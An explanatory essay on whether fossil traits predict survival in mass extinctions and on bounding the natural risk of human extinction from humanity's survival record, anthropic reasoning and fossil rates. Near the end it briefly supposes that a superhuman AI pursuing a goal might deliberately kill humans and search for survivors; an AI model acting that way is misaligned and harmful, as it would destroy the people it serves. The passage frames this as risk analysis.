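If the same traits decided survival in every mass extinction, a model based on one event should predict which genera died out in another. Foster, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How predictable are mass extinction events?*, using the extinctions at the ends of the Permian, Triassic and Cretaceous. They described 635, 649 and 1,358 marine genera respectively by nine traits, including how each genus fed and moved, what its shell was made of and how widespread it was.

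Researchers trained a machine-learning model on 80% of the genera from one of three extinction events and tested it on all the genera from another. They scored the model on whether it ranked genera that died out as more at risk than genera that survived, which allows a fair comparison between events of different severity. Models trained on one event were poor at predicting which genera died out in another. In most ordinary intervals, a genus's range and number of species were the best predictors of extinction, but neither had a strong influence in these three events.

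Foster and colleagues blame changes in marine life and in the Earth itself between the events. They conclude that past extinctions are unlikely to help predict which species would die in a future mass extinction. Their task was also much easier than predicting the fate of humans, since they used marine invertebrates to predict the fate of other marine invertebrates.

### Who survived the end of the Permian?

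The predictions are poor partly because mass extinctions kill in different ways. The end-Permian extinction followed huge volcanic eruptions whose gases warmed the oceans and left them short of oxygen. According to Stanford University's *Researchers confirm cause of Earth's biggest mass extinction* (2026), the extinction killed nearly all brachiopods but only about half of the molluscs, the group that includes clams and snails.

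In *Differences in physiological tolerance to global warming caused the Permian-Triassic transition*, Marquez, Penn and colleagues (2026) studied living animals to find out why different groups dominated the seafloor before and after the extinction. They collected relatives of both the earlier groups, such as brachiopods, and the later ones. They put the animals in chambers and measured how their oxygen use changed as the water warmed.

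In cool water, the older groups could survive at oxygen levels that would have suffocated the newer ones. But when the water warmed, the older groups' need for oxygen rose much faster, and their slow metabolisms could not keep up. Clams and snails need more oxygen to begin with, but their gills and muscles let them take in more when demand rises.

When Marquez and colleagues put these differences into a model of the changing ocean, the older groups lost more of their habitat, which matches the fossils. Erik Sperling, the study's senior author, told Stanford University that the work settled the question of what caused the extinction.

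The team also estimated tolerances from where species live today. But all of this evidence comes from living animals, and living brachiopods descend from the few that survived. If those survivors tolerated heat better than the brachiopods that died out, the original difference between brachiopods and clams would have been larger than the experiments measured, which would strengthen the team's conclusion.

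*Respiratory protein-driven selectivity during the Permian-Triassic mass extinction* focuses on a different trait, the proteins that carry oxygen around the body. Earlier researchers attributed the deaths to extra carbon dioxide, because animals with heavy chalky shells and simple circulation died in greater numbers. Sperling accepts that more acidic water may have contributed but thinks it was far from the main cause. These explanations are hard to separate because the same animals often had heavy shells, simple circulation and slow metabolisms.

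The end-Cretaceous extinction had a different cause and different victims. *Selectivity of mass extinctions* (Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues, 2023) reports that animals thought to be sensitive to acidic water survived it better than others, the reverse of the end-Permian pattern. In simulations of marine ecosystems after the asteroid impact, darkness and extinction thresholds that depended on body size together accounted for most of the fossil pattern (Ying, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026, *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns*). How much energy plankton needed and how they obtained it affected whether they survived.

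### The same traits, a different outcome

A group can survive one crisis and die out in another even if its traits haven't changed. Trilobites survived two mass extinctions before dying out in the end-Permian one. Haijun Song's team offers an explanation in the study of 12 marine groups described in the previous section: a mass extinction was a serious danger only to groups whose relative diversity had already fallen below about 0.2.

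马 reports that Song and colleagues attribute the long declines to competition. Groups kept competing with similar animals while producing fewer and fewer new species, until they had little diversity left from which to recover. Many had survived several earlier mass extinctions because they were still diverse. On this view, the environmental disaster that ends a group gets too much of the blame, because an equally severe one might have done little harm 100 million years earlier.

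Song warns that brachiopods and bryozoans have been declining in this way for tens of millions of years and are at high risk as the oceans warm. Only about 400 species of brachiopods remain, compared with 10,000 to 15,000 species of bivalves. In the experiments by Marquez and colleagues, brachiopods coped worse with warm, low-oxygen water than with any other condition tested, so both their history and their physiology suggest they are at risk.

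The two studies make it harder to list traits that keep a species safe. Marquez and colleagues' work implies that the value of a trait depends on the threat, and Song's work implies that the condition of the group also matters. A forecaster applying either study to humans has to specify the threat.

### Body size has no single effect

The evidence is mixed on whether large animals go extinct first, though people often assume they do because the dinosaurs and the mammoths are the best-known victims of extinction. Payne and colleagues report that in many classes of marine animals, smaller genera were at greater risk in ordinary times. Among land mammals, size had no general link with extinction until the Pleistocene, the period of the ice ages, when large mammals disappeared as humans spread.

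In the end-Cretaceous extinction, larger fish, lizards and snakes were more likely to die out than smaller ones, but size had no apparent effect among bivalves and gastropods. Larger brachiopods were also more likely to die out at the end of the Permian.

Among foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures with shells, the link between size and extinction also varied from one crisis to another. *High extinction risk in large foraminifera during past and future mass extinctions* reports that the median volume of the genera that died out was about 3.5 times that of the survivors at the end of the Permian, and about 3.9 times at the end of the Cretaceous. At the end of the Triassic, victims and survivors were about the same size, and in two other crises the difference was too small to be significant.

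Body size probably affects survival through other traits that go with it. A large animal usually needs more food and oxygen, breeds more slowly and belongs to a smaller population, but it can also travel further and store more energy. Which of these traits matters most depends on what is killing the animals.

### How humans compare

Their wide geographic range is the best reason to think humans are safer than the average mammal. People live on every continent except Antarctica, on remote islands and in climates from the Arctic to the Sahara. A drought, an ordinary eruption or a new predator in one region would leave people elsewhere untouched. Such local dangers ended most species, and humans are very well protected against them.

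A large population gives humans less protection from extinction than it seems to. There are more than eight billion people, but Harnik and colleagues found that local abundance did little to protect marine genera once range and habitat were taken into account. The passenger pigeon of North America numbered in the billions in the 19th century and was extinct by 1914. A large population takes longer to die out and is more likely to include someone who survives by luck, but its size doesn't help much against a threat that keeps killing until nobody is left.

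A varied diet also counts in our favour. We can live on plants, fish, meat or almost any mixture of them, and we cook food we could not otherwise digest. Balisi and colleagues' work on fossil dogs suggests that a varied diet helps a species survive, since the species that ate the most or the least meat tended not to last as long.

People can eat many kinds of food, but most of their food now comes from farms, and a few cereals provide much of it. Foraging could feed only a small fraction of the present population. If dust from an impact blocked the sun for several years, harvests would fail on every continent at once, and being able to eat a varied diet would help only those who could still find food.

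Dependence on farming increases the risk of a catastrophe much more than the risk of extinction. If a famine killed 99.9% of people, about eight million would remain. That is within the range of estimates for the world's population before farming began, so low numbers alone would not cause extinction. But the survivors might lack the skills of earlier foragers, and they would be living in a damaged environment.

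Large bodies and slow reproduction look like humans' worst traits for survival. An adult human is larger than most mammals, needs food every day and usually has one child at a time. In Ying and colleagues' model of a darkened sea, high energy needs were dangerous, as they would be on land.

Slow reproduction raises extinction risk most when a threat persists. A population that can grow by at most 3% a year will shrink if something kills an extra 4% of it every year, while a population of mice could easily make up the same loss. Slow reproduction probably helps explain why so many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

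After a single disaster, slow reproduction is less of a problem. If 10,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 1% a year, the population would return to eight billion in under 1,400 years. The danger is in the first few decades, when a bad winter or an epidemic could kill everyone in a small group before it grew.

### Can clams tell us anything about people?

Some of these results clearly don't apply to humans. Brachiopods died because warm water holds less oxygen and their bodies needed more of it. People breathe air, whose oxygen content would barely change with a few degrees of warming. Heat can also kill people, but in different ways and at different temperatures.

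Most of the studies also count genera, and a genus can survive the loss of most of its species. Humans are one species, so estimates based on genera don't apply directly to them.

The finding about range is more likely to apply to humans, but that depends on why a wide range protects a genus. Widespread genera may survive because a disaster rarely reaches every place they live. If so, the protection should extend to any species with scattered populations, including humans. Alternatively, some genera may have bodies that tolerate many conditions, and this tolerance may explain both their wide range and their survival.

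Humans would gain less from the second kind of protection. People tolerate cold badly without clothing, and they live in the Arctic thanks to clothing, shelter, fuel and skills learned from others. A society in collapse could lose some of these within a generation. Human range is therefore a better sign of what people can tolerate with working technology than of what they could tolerate without it.

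Human populations are also less separate than those of most widespread animals. A disease can cross an ocean in a day, and a failed harvest in one country raises food prices in others. These connections can also reduce risk, because trade can bring relief. But ten populations that share supplies and infections protect a species less than ten separate ones would.

Humans differ most from species such as trilobites in their ability to plan. They can store food for a bad year, move their children away from an eruption or try to deflect an asteroid. Traits such as diet are more or less fixed in a fossil species, but humans can change their diet within weeks if they know how. Foresight is also a trait, but it doesn't vary among the marine fossils, so regression on those fossils cannot estimate its effect on survival.

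ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that human extinction would take events that have been very unlikely in the past or have no precedent at all. That fits with humans' wide geographic range and many ways of getting food. We can't tell from the fossil traits whether anyone would survive an asteroid like the one that ended the Cretaceous. Our range and varied diet make it more likely that some group would survive, while our large bodies, slow reproduction and the failure of farming make it less likely.

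### The case for pessimism

Henry Gee, who trained as a palaeontologist, is much more pessimistic about humans and expects them to die out within 10,000 years. Three of his reasons, falling births, low genetic diversity and climate change, concern human traits or circumstances, so they are worth comparing with the evidence on which traits predicted survival.

Falling births could in principle end the species on Gee's timetable. If every generation were 30% smaller than the one before, eight billion people would shrink to about a million in 25 generations, or roughly 750 years. But birth rates would have to stay low in every community throughout. If one community of a million people grew by 30% per generation while everyone else declined, it would have about 700 million members after the same 25 generations. Some of its children would no doubt choose to have smaller families, as their neighbours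 do, but extinction would require all such communities to do the same.

Humans are less genetically diverse than chimpanzees, a weakness that may make them more vulnerable to a new disease. Yet chimpanzees are the endangered species, because hunting and forest loss have reduced their numbers and range. This is only one case, but it agrees with the marine evidence that range is a strong guide to risk.

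Climate change could make some regions too hot or dry to live in. Straube (2026), in *The Extinction Risk Range Change Relationship*, examined whether fossil genera were at risk of extinction because they had lost range or because their range was small. Among genera with the same range, having lost territory made little difference, although the best predictions used both measures. If this applies to people, their risk would depend mostly on how much range they had left. Losing even a quarter of the land they now occupy would cause enormous suffering but leave them with a wider range than almost any other large mammal.

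Gee gives better reasons to expect humanity to become smaller and poorer than to expect it to disappear. But those reasons also point to a weakness in the optimistic case, which relies on humans' current range, diet and numbers. A forecast that covers thousands of years has to allow for all three to change.

### How far to adjust the base rate

For ordinary natural hazards, a forecaster could reasonably put humans below the average extinction rate for mammals, but nobody has measured how far below. Monarrez and colleagues estimated effects for seafloor genera over intervals of millions of years, and no method exists for converting those effects into a reduction in risk for one land mammal species over a century.

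The adjustment for geographic range should also depend on the hazard. A wide range protects a species well against a danger that stays in one region. Mass extinctions are the closer comparison for a hazard that reaches every continent at once, such as an impact winter or the failure of a technology used worldwide, so a wide range should lower the risk estimate much less in those cases.

Forecasters also risk counting the same advantage twice, because the fossil species behind the mammal average are mostly widespread. Suppose the true rate is 2 E/MSY for all mammals and 1 E/MSY for widespread ones. A palaeontologist whose fossils come mostly from widespread species will measure a rate close to 1 E/MSY. A forecaster who then halves that rate because humans are widespread will get about 0.5 E/MSY instead of the correct 1 E/MSY.

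## How likely is human extinction from natural causes?

*Homo sapiens* has survived eruptions, impacts, ice ages and epidemics for at least 200,000 years, which is more direct evidence about the risk of human extinction than how long other species lasted. This makes a natural extinction risk above about 0.7% per century very hard to believe. The true figure is probably much lower, and fossils suggest it is closer to 0.01%.

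Humanity's survival is difficult to use as evidence about extinction risk because, if humans had gone extinct, nobody would be here to observe it. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in general, but it probably makes little difference to the upper limit on the risk of human extinction from natural causes.

### An upper limit from survival

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worked out which extinction rates are too high to fit humans' survival so far. In the constant-rate model, a species with a yearly extinction chance of μ survives t years with probability e^(−μt). Researchers know t but not μ, so they use the formula to calculate the likelihood of each rate, which is the probability that humans would have survived this long if that rate were correct. Humans had an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years at a rate of one in a million per year, but only about one chance in 485 million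 at a rate of one in 10,000 per year.

The team compared each rate with a very low one, one in 100 million per year, at which survival was almost certain. The relative likelihood of a higher rate is then very close to e^(−μt). To find the highest rate they would accept, they chose a relative likelihood r and solved for μ:

e^(−μt) = r, so μ = ln(1/r) / t

If the annual risk of extinction is constant, the risk that gives humanity a probability r of surviving 200,000 years is ln(1/r) / 200,000. For r = 0.1, this is about 2.3 / 200,000 = 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000 per year. For r = one in a million, it is about 13.8 / 200,000 = 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are modestly confident that the natural risk is below 1 in 87,000 per year and almost certain that it is below 1 in 14,000.

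The limits get tighter if humanity is older:

| Starting point | Years survived | Limit at r = 0.1 | Per century | Limit at r = one in a million | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 per year | 0.12% | 1 in 14,000 per year | 0.69% |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.073% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.44% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 0.039% | 1 in 43,000 | 0.23% |
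| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 0.012% | 1 in 140,000 | 0.069% |

The limit based on two million years of *Homo* is the least reliable one for our own species, because it leaves out the extinction of every other species in the genus.

If the risk varied over time, the limit applies to its average. The limit also applies to today's risk as long as natural hazards have not become more dangerous to humans, and in some ways they have clearly become less dangerous. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord points out that humans lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the 200,000 years, so a change in that continent's climate might have threatened all of them.

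However, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the risk researcher Seth Baum, who warns that the limit doesn't account for how natural hazards might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Early humans didn't depend on power grids or imported grain. The limit also excludes new hazards such as nuclear weapons.

### Why the limit is not an estimate

The likelihood e^(−μt) is highest when μ is zero, so survival alone always favours a lower rate over a higher one. Risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million per year are both within the 1 in 87,000 limit. Nothing in the calculation makes the true rate more likely to be close to the limit than far below it.

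The chance that the rate is that high also depends on what someone believed beforehand, so a relative likelihood of 0.1 doesn't mean the chance is 10%. Suppose someone thought a rate of 1 in 87,000 was ten times as likely as a rate near zero. Learning that humans have survived 200,000 years would multiply those odds by 0.1, making the two rates equally likely. If they had started with odds of ten to one against the higher rate, the odds would become a hundred to one against.

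To estimate the natural extinction rate from how long humans have survived, a forecaster has to assume how plausible different rates were to begin with. If all rates were equally plausible, the average rate after 200,000 years of survival is 1 in 200,000 per year, or 0.05% per century. Giving low rates more weight at the start lowers the estimate.

### Looking back as a survivor

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record of past disasters. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this bias makes people underestimate the frequency of disasters that could have prevented their existence.

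Their example is an eruption as large as Toba. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 worlds, 50 have an eruption, and humans survive in five of those. With the 50 worlds that have no eruption, that leaves 55 worlds with people, and only five of them (9%) have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high.

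The gap widens as the disaster becomes deadlier. An event that always kills everyone would leave no one to find its traces, however often it happens. Ćirković and colleagues call this hidden part of history the anthropic shadow. They think it affects estimates for asteroid impacts, supereruptions, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares, because those estimates rely heavily on evidence from Earth. It has little effect on the estimated risk from a passing black hole, because astronomers can work out that risk from the stars around us.

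Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had made the same argument about disasters that destroy whole planets. If observers take billions of years to evolve, they will always find that their planet has lasted billions of years. They avoided this problem by using the date of Earth's formation. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters strike a planet less than once per billion years.

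### Four models of how observers arise

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this bias could weaken their own limit. They defined an observer species as one that can collect reliable data on its own survival, for example by dating fossils, and analyse them. They then asked how likely a 200,000-year record would be among species that last long enough to become observers. The answer depends on how observers arise, so they tried four models:

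| How observers arise | Possible example | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One step, equally likely in any year | A chance mutation makes language possible | Raises it by less than a factor of two |
| One step that becomes more likely over time | Growing populations speed up cultural change | Modest, unless early observers are almost impossible |
| Several steps in sequence | Tools, culture and language develop in turn | Modest, unless early observers are almost impossible |
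| A fixed waiting time | Traits build up at a set pace | Can remove it completely |

In the model with one step that is equally likely in any year, let θ be the yearly chance of that step. The likelihood becomes

e^(−μt) × [1 + (μ/θ)(1 − e^(−θt))]

If observers arise quickly, θ is large and the bracket is close to 1, so the result is approximately the original formula. If they arise very slowly, the bracket approaches its maximum of 1 + μt. Even then, the limit of 1 in 87,000 per year rises only to about 1 in 51,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

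The effect is small because a high extinction rate leaves little time to become an observer. Suppose species die out after 1,000 years on average, while becoming an observer would take a million years on average. Very few species would become observers, and those that did would do so unusually early, typically after about 1,000 years, so their records would be short. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still strong evidence against such a high extinction rate.

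If the waiting time is fixed at τ years, no observer can appear sooner, so only survival after the wait counts as evidence, and the likelihood is e^(−μ(t − τ)). A wait of 190,000 years leaves 10,000 years that count, and the limit at r = 0.1 rises to about 1 in 4,300 per year, or 2.3% per century. A wait of 200,000 years leaves no years that count. All observers would then see at least 200,000 years of past survival, whether species usually last a thousand years or a billion, so they could not use this record to tell which is true.

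Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed wait implausible. If species lasted 10,000 years on average, the chance of one lasting 200,000 years would be about one in 485 million (their paper gives one in 200 million). A model that allows for that much luck in survival should also allow for some luck in developing science early. The model with several steps can approximate a fixed wait, but only with about 16 steps, which put the chance of observers arising within 100,000 years below 0.02%.

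They also note that modern human behaviour appeared at different times in different places. Art, ornaments and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there is evidence of art and advanced tools in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. This suggests that culture didn't develop on a fixed timetable. It's weaker evidence about the timing of science, which came much later everywhere.

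The record still gives a useful limit on the extinction rate even if observers needed some time to arise. Suppose they could not arise in the first 100,000 years but had the same chance of doing so in every year after that. The limit at r = 0.1 would then be between 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 26,000 per year. The record would be worthless only if observers had been practically impossible until very recently.

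### Does the anthropic shadow exist?

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that forecasters don't need to correct for the anthropic shadow at all. In Thomas's view, people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they couldn't have had different evidence.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart. If they choose ten centenarians who follow the diet, they learn very little from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack, because anyone who had would not have been alive to be chosen. But if they choose ten young people who follow it and all ten reach 100, that is good evidence for the diet, because any of them could have died earlier.

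To decide which case is more like ours, Thomas imagines a Martian, Jill, whose planet has no extinction risk. Jill would still exist if everyone on Earth had died, so no part of Earth's history is hidden from her. She sees that humans have lasted a long time and infers that their extinction rate is low. A human with the same records knows everything relevant that Jill knows. The only important difference is that the human can say "I am the human", and Thomas sees no reason why that should change the estimate of the rate.

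This seems to conflict with the 5.5-fold error that Ćirković and colleagues calculated. Their arithmetic is correct, but it is a mistake to use that figure to correct the observed frequency. Suppose 10,000 dangerous planets each have a 50% chance of an eruption in every period, and 10,000 safer planets each have a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%. On both kinds of planet, each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone.

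1. After 11 periods, people survive on about 14 dangerous planets and 3,900 safer ones.
2. Of these, about 5 dangerous planets and 385 safer ones have had exactly one eruption.
3. A survivor who finds one eruption in 11 periods is therefore about 70 times as likely to be on a safer planet, where the true chance is one in 11.

Survivors on a dangerous planet typically see about one eruption in 11 periods, far fewer than the true chance would suggest, so their record understates the danger. But hardly anyone survives that long on such a planet. Long survival is therefore evidence that eruptions are rare, and this offsets the bias in the record.

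Thomas makes a similar objection to the four observer models. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans lasted long enough to become observers, but that is also evidence of a low extinction rate. The full evidence is that humans became observers within 200,000 years and are still here. Its likelihood is

(chance that observers arise within 200,000 years) × e^(−μt)

The chance in brackets assumes that the species survives, so it is the same for every extinction rate and doesn't affect how the rates compare. The limits are therefore the same as the original ones, even if observers need a fixed 200,000 years to appear.

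Thomas's argument depends on counting our own survival as evidence. This was easy to justify in the planet example, because both kinds of planet existed and we could count the survivors on each. It is harder to justify if every planet has the same unknown eruption rate and the universe is so large that people survive somewhere whatever the rate is. A critic could then say that some people were always going to survive, so their existence is not evidence about the rate.

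Thomas replies that people should match their beliefs to the known chances, a principle that Thomas (2021) develops in more detail in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*. If humans had an 82% chance of lasting this long at a given extinction rate, the likelihood to use is 82%, however many other worlds there are. Thomas expects this step to be controversial. But a critic has to explain why Jill and a human should draw different conclusions from the same records, and it's hard to see what the explanation would be.

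The earlier forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* similarly argued that simple estimates from past frequencies are probably fine, though its writer acknowledged that many smart people disagreed and admitted a high chance of having missed something.

The dispute makes little difference to the limits from the human record unless early observers were almost impossible. If they were possible, the 2019 models give limits close to the original ones, and Thomas's argument gives exactly the original ones.

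### Checks against other species and past disasters

Other species provide a check that doesn't depend on this dispute. If natural hazards were much deadlier than the human record suggests, they should also have quickly driven other mammals extinct, and most of those extinctions would not have stopped humans from evolving. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years without becoming an observer species in this sense, so our need for a long history can't explain its survival.

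The highest mammal estimate, 1.8 E/MSY, is an extinction risk of about 1 in 560,000 per year, and the uncorrected hominin median is about 1 in 890,000. Both are far below the limits from 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, but the mammal estimate is above the tightest limit from the genus *Homo*, 1 in 870,000. At 1.8 E/MSY, a lineage would have a 2.7% chance of lasting two million years. Our lineage may have been safer than that, or lucky, and either is a reason not to rely on the genus limit alone.

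Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared the limit with how often possible disasters occur. The limit would be wrong if any type of disaster that always killed everyone happened more often than the limit allows.

| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
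| Eruption of over 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 to 1.1 million years | 1 in 170 to 1 in 11,000 |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
| Nearby gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

Only the eruptions come close to the limits from *Homo sapiens*. The estimate of one eruption every 17,000 years is slightly below the most conservative limit of one every 14,000, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe it as exceeding that limit. It does exceed the limit of 1 in 87,000 per year. If the estimate is correct, humans have lived through about 12 of these eruptions. Using r = 0.1 again, the chance that a typical one kills everyone is below about 20%.

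The other great apes are better evidence on this point, because humans could still study the record if some of those apes had died out. Most show no population crash around the time of Toba, though eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may be exceptions. Volcanologists also doubt that a single eruption could kill everyone, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh.

Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids better by looking for the asteroids themselves than by averaging over past impacts. They have tracked about 95% of asteroids over a kilometre across. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact of that size in the coming century, far below the long-run average of 1 in 5,000. A telescope survey also avoids most of the selection problem, since it counts asteroids now in space.

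Mass extinctions are rarer still. Even if every one would have killed all humans, the risk would be far below the limit.

### What fossils add to human survival

Human survival so far is strong evidence against high extinction rates, but it can't distinguish between low ones. The chance of lasting 200,000 years is 92% at 0.4 E/MSY and 70% at 1.8 E/MSY, so the human record fits both of the main estimates from fossil mammals. Because the fossil record includes species that died out, it can provide an estimate of the extinction rate and not just an upper limit. For mammals, that estimate is about one in a million per year, less than a tenth of the upper limit from *Homo sapiens* at r = 0.1.

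Fossils and rocks also record hazards too rare to show up in human history. A disaster that strikes once every ten million years on average has a 98% chance of not happening in a given 200,000-year period.

But an estimate from fossils assumes that humans are similar enough to the species in the sample, while the limit based on how long humans have survived doesn't rely on data from other species. A forecaster can combine the two, using human survival to reject very high extinction rates and fossils to choose among the remaining rates.

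### Gott's estimate from elapsed time

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how much longer something will last from its age alone. He assumes that the present is not a special moment, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere in humanity's total lifetime. It therefore has a 95% chance of falling in the middle 95% of that lifetime. If humanity is 2.5% of the way through, its future is 39 times as long as its past, and if it is 97.5% of the way through, its future is 1/39 as long. For a species 200,000 years old, that gives a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

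Gott's rule gives a chance of 1/(1 + Y) that something will last for at least another Y times its present age. A century is 1/2,000 of humanity's present age, so the rule gives humans about a 0.05% chance of extinction in the next century.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that this reasoning works only while the age is unknown. In a random group of dogs, about half will be in the first half of their lives, but it doesn't follow that a particular 12-year-old dog has a 50% chance of reaching 24. In 1999 Caves found six dogs over ten years old among the pets of colleagues and students, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not reach twice its age. Gott declined. By 2008 all six had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

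Once the age is known, the prediction depends on what the person predicting already believed about how long such things last. Caves shows that Gott's rule follows only if that person began with no idea of the time scale, which means giving a total duration T a weight proportional to 1/T².

Gott defends his rule on the grounds that we have no data on how long other intelligent species last. Fossils do show how long other mammal species last, so whether the rule applies to humans depends on whether those mammals are similar enough to us to be informative. If they are, early extinction and very long survival are both less likely than Gott's rule implies. At 1 E/MSY, the chance of extinction within 5,100 years is 0.5%, compared with Gott's 2.5%, and the chance of lasting more than another 7.8 million years is 0.04%, again compared with 2.5%.

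### Ord's figure in The Precipice

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord puts the total natural risk at about one in 10,000 per century, as reported in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). He starts from the same survival record, which spans 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1% per century, humans would have had about one chance in 540 million of surviving that long.

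According to the forum post *Summary of The Precipice*, this record lets us be extremely confident that the risk is below 0.34% per century, with a best guess below 0.05%. At 0.34%, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries is about one in 1,000. Ord's limit is lower than the 0.69% that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reached because they used a more demanding standard of one in a million.

Our survival alone doesn't justify an estimate as low as one in 10,000. That requires further evidence, such as how long other species lasted or what scientists know about particular hazards. The summary also gives a much lower figure, one in a million per century, which is probably too low as an overall estimate because it assumes that only a mass extinction could threaten a species as widespread as ours.

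Ord's estimate assumes that natural hazards have not become more dangerous, so it leaves out natural pandemics, which modern travel may have made worse. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord also addresses the selection problem by arguing that if the risk were high, nearly everyone asking about it would live much earlier in their species' history. Koehler objects that a much younger humanity might not have been clever enough to ask. Ord grants that this complicates the argument and that some theories of observation selection could undermine parts of the book.

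The estimate is also rough. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the numbers are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

Ord's figure also includes disasters that permanently destroy humanity's potential without causing extinction, such as a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover. Ord puts the risk from supereruptions at about one in 10,000 per century, which is most of the total, and according to the summary most of that risk comes from permanent collapse. We can't learn much about the risk of collapse from fossils or the human record, because for most of the 2,000 centuries there was no civilisation to collapse. If Ord is right about supereruptions, the natural risk of extinction itself is probably well below one in 10,000 per century.

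## Does a low natural risk say anything about new technologies?

A low natural risk puts no direct limit on the risk from a new technology. Humans have lived with asteroids and eruptions for at least 200,000 years but with nuclear weapons for only 81, and surviving 81 years rules out only very high levels of risk. The natural record still has some indirect relevance, because it suggests that killing every human is hard.

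### Two risks with different records

Suppose the total extinction rate is the sum of a natural rate and a new rate, where the new rate comes from nuclear weapons. Humans have faced the two for different lengths of time, so their chance of surviving until now was

e^(−200,000 × natural rate) × e^(−81 × new rate)

If natural causes had posed a 1 in 1,000 risk of human extinction each year, our survival to the present would have been practically impossible, but the same annual risk from nuclear weapons would have left a 92% chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945.

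The formula from the previous section, ln(1/r)/t, gives a limit for each rate. At a relative likelihood of 0.1, the limit on the nuclear rate is 2.3/81, or about 2.8% a year. This limit is about 2,500 times weaker than the one on natural risk.

| Hazard | Years of exposure | Highest yearly chance at r = 0.1 | Chance per century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | 200,000 | 0.001% | 0.12% |
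| Industrial technology | 250 | 0.9% | 60% |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 2.8% | 94% |
| A technology four years old | 4 | 44% | Almost 100% |

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. That is too short to rule out even a high risk of extinction. If chatbots had carried a 10% chance of causing extinction every year, people would still have had a 66% chance of being here now.

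These are upper limits, not estimates, so a high limit is no reason to think the risk is high. A short record does little to change people's beliefs. Suppose that in 1945 a forecaster gave odds of ten to one against nuclear weapons posing a 1% yearly risk of extinction rather than a risk near zero. After 81 years of survival, the odds should be about 22 to one against. Ruling out a yearly risk of 0.1% by the same standard would take 2,300 years without extinction.

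### What the natural limit adds

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that a low natural risk limits how much of the total extinction risk can come from natural hazards. If the total is 1% per century, natural hazards can account for at most 0.12 percentage points of it (at r = 0.1), so at least 88% of the risk must come from human activity. The low natural risk doesn't show that the total is 1%.

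Natural hazards may also help show how hard it is to kill everyone. Freitas-Groff collected estimates for known extinction threats, including asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks, and used them as one reference class for superhuman AI. Their weighted average was about a 0.005% chance of extinction over 50 years. One argument for using this class is that extinction requires almost everyone to die at around the same time, which should be unlikely whatever the cause.

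Freitas-Groff expects that figure to be too low for AI. It's hard to kill every human by accident, but a system pursuing a goal might do it on purpose. Unlike an asteroid, such a system could search for survivors. If this is right, natural hazards are a better guide to technologies that could do harm by accident, such as pollutants, than to ones that can plan.

The survival record can also correct forecasts based on more recent history. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt found that the rate of fast catastrophes was roughly proportional to 1 divided by the share of people killed. Extending that pattern to a share of 100%, which Steinhardt doesn't do, would give an extinction rate of 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, humans would have had essentially no chance of lasting 200,000 years. Unless catastrophes have become much more common, the pattern must stop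 holding at some share below 100%, at least for the kinds of war, famine and epidemic that people faced before modern weapons.

### Natural hazards that people make worse

Some hazards, such as a natural disease that spreads through modern travel, are neither purely natural nor purely technological. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, argues that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record or earlier analyses suggest.

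Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest asking how much modern conditions would have to increase the natural risk for a claim to be true:

amplification = claimed yearly risk / limit on the natural yearly risk

For example, someone might claim that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. If the natural risk is below 1 in 14,000, the most cautious limit, that claim can be true only if modern conditions have made the risk at least 14 times as high. With the tightest limit, 1 in 870,000, the factor is 870. Even at a factor of 14, modern conditions would account for about 93% of the risk.

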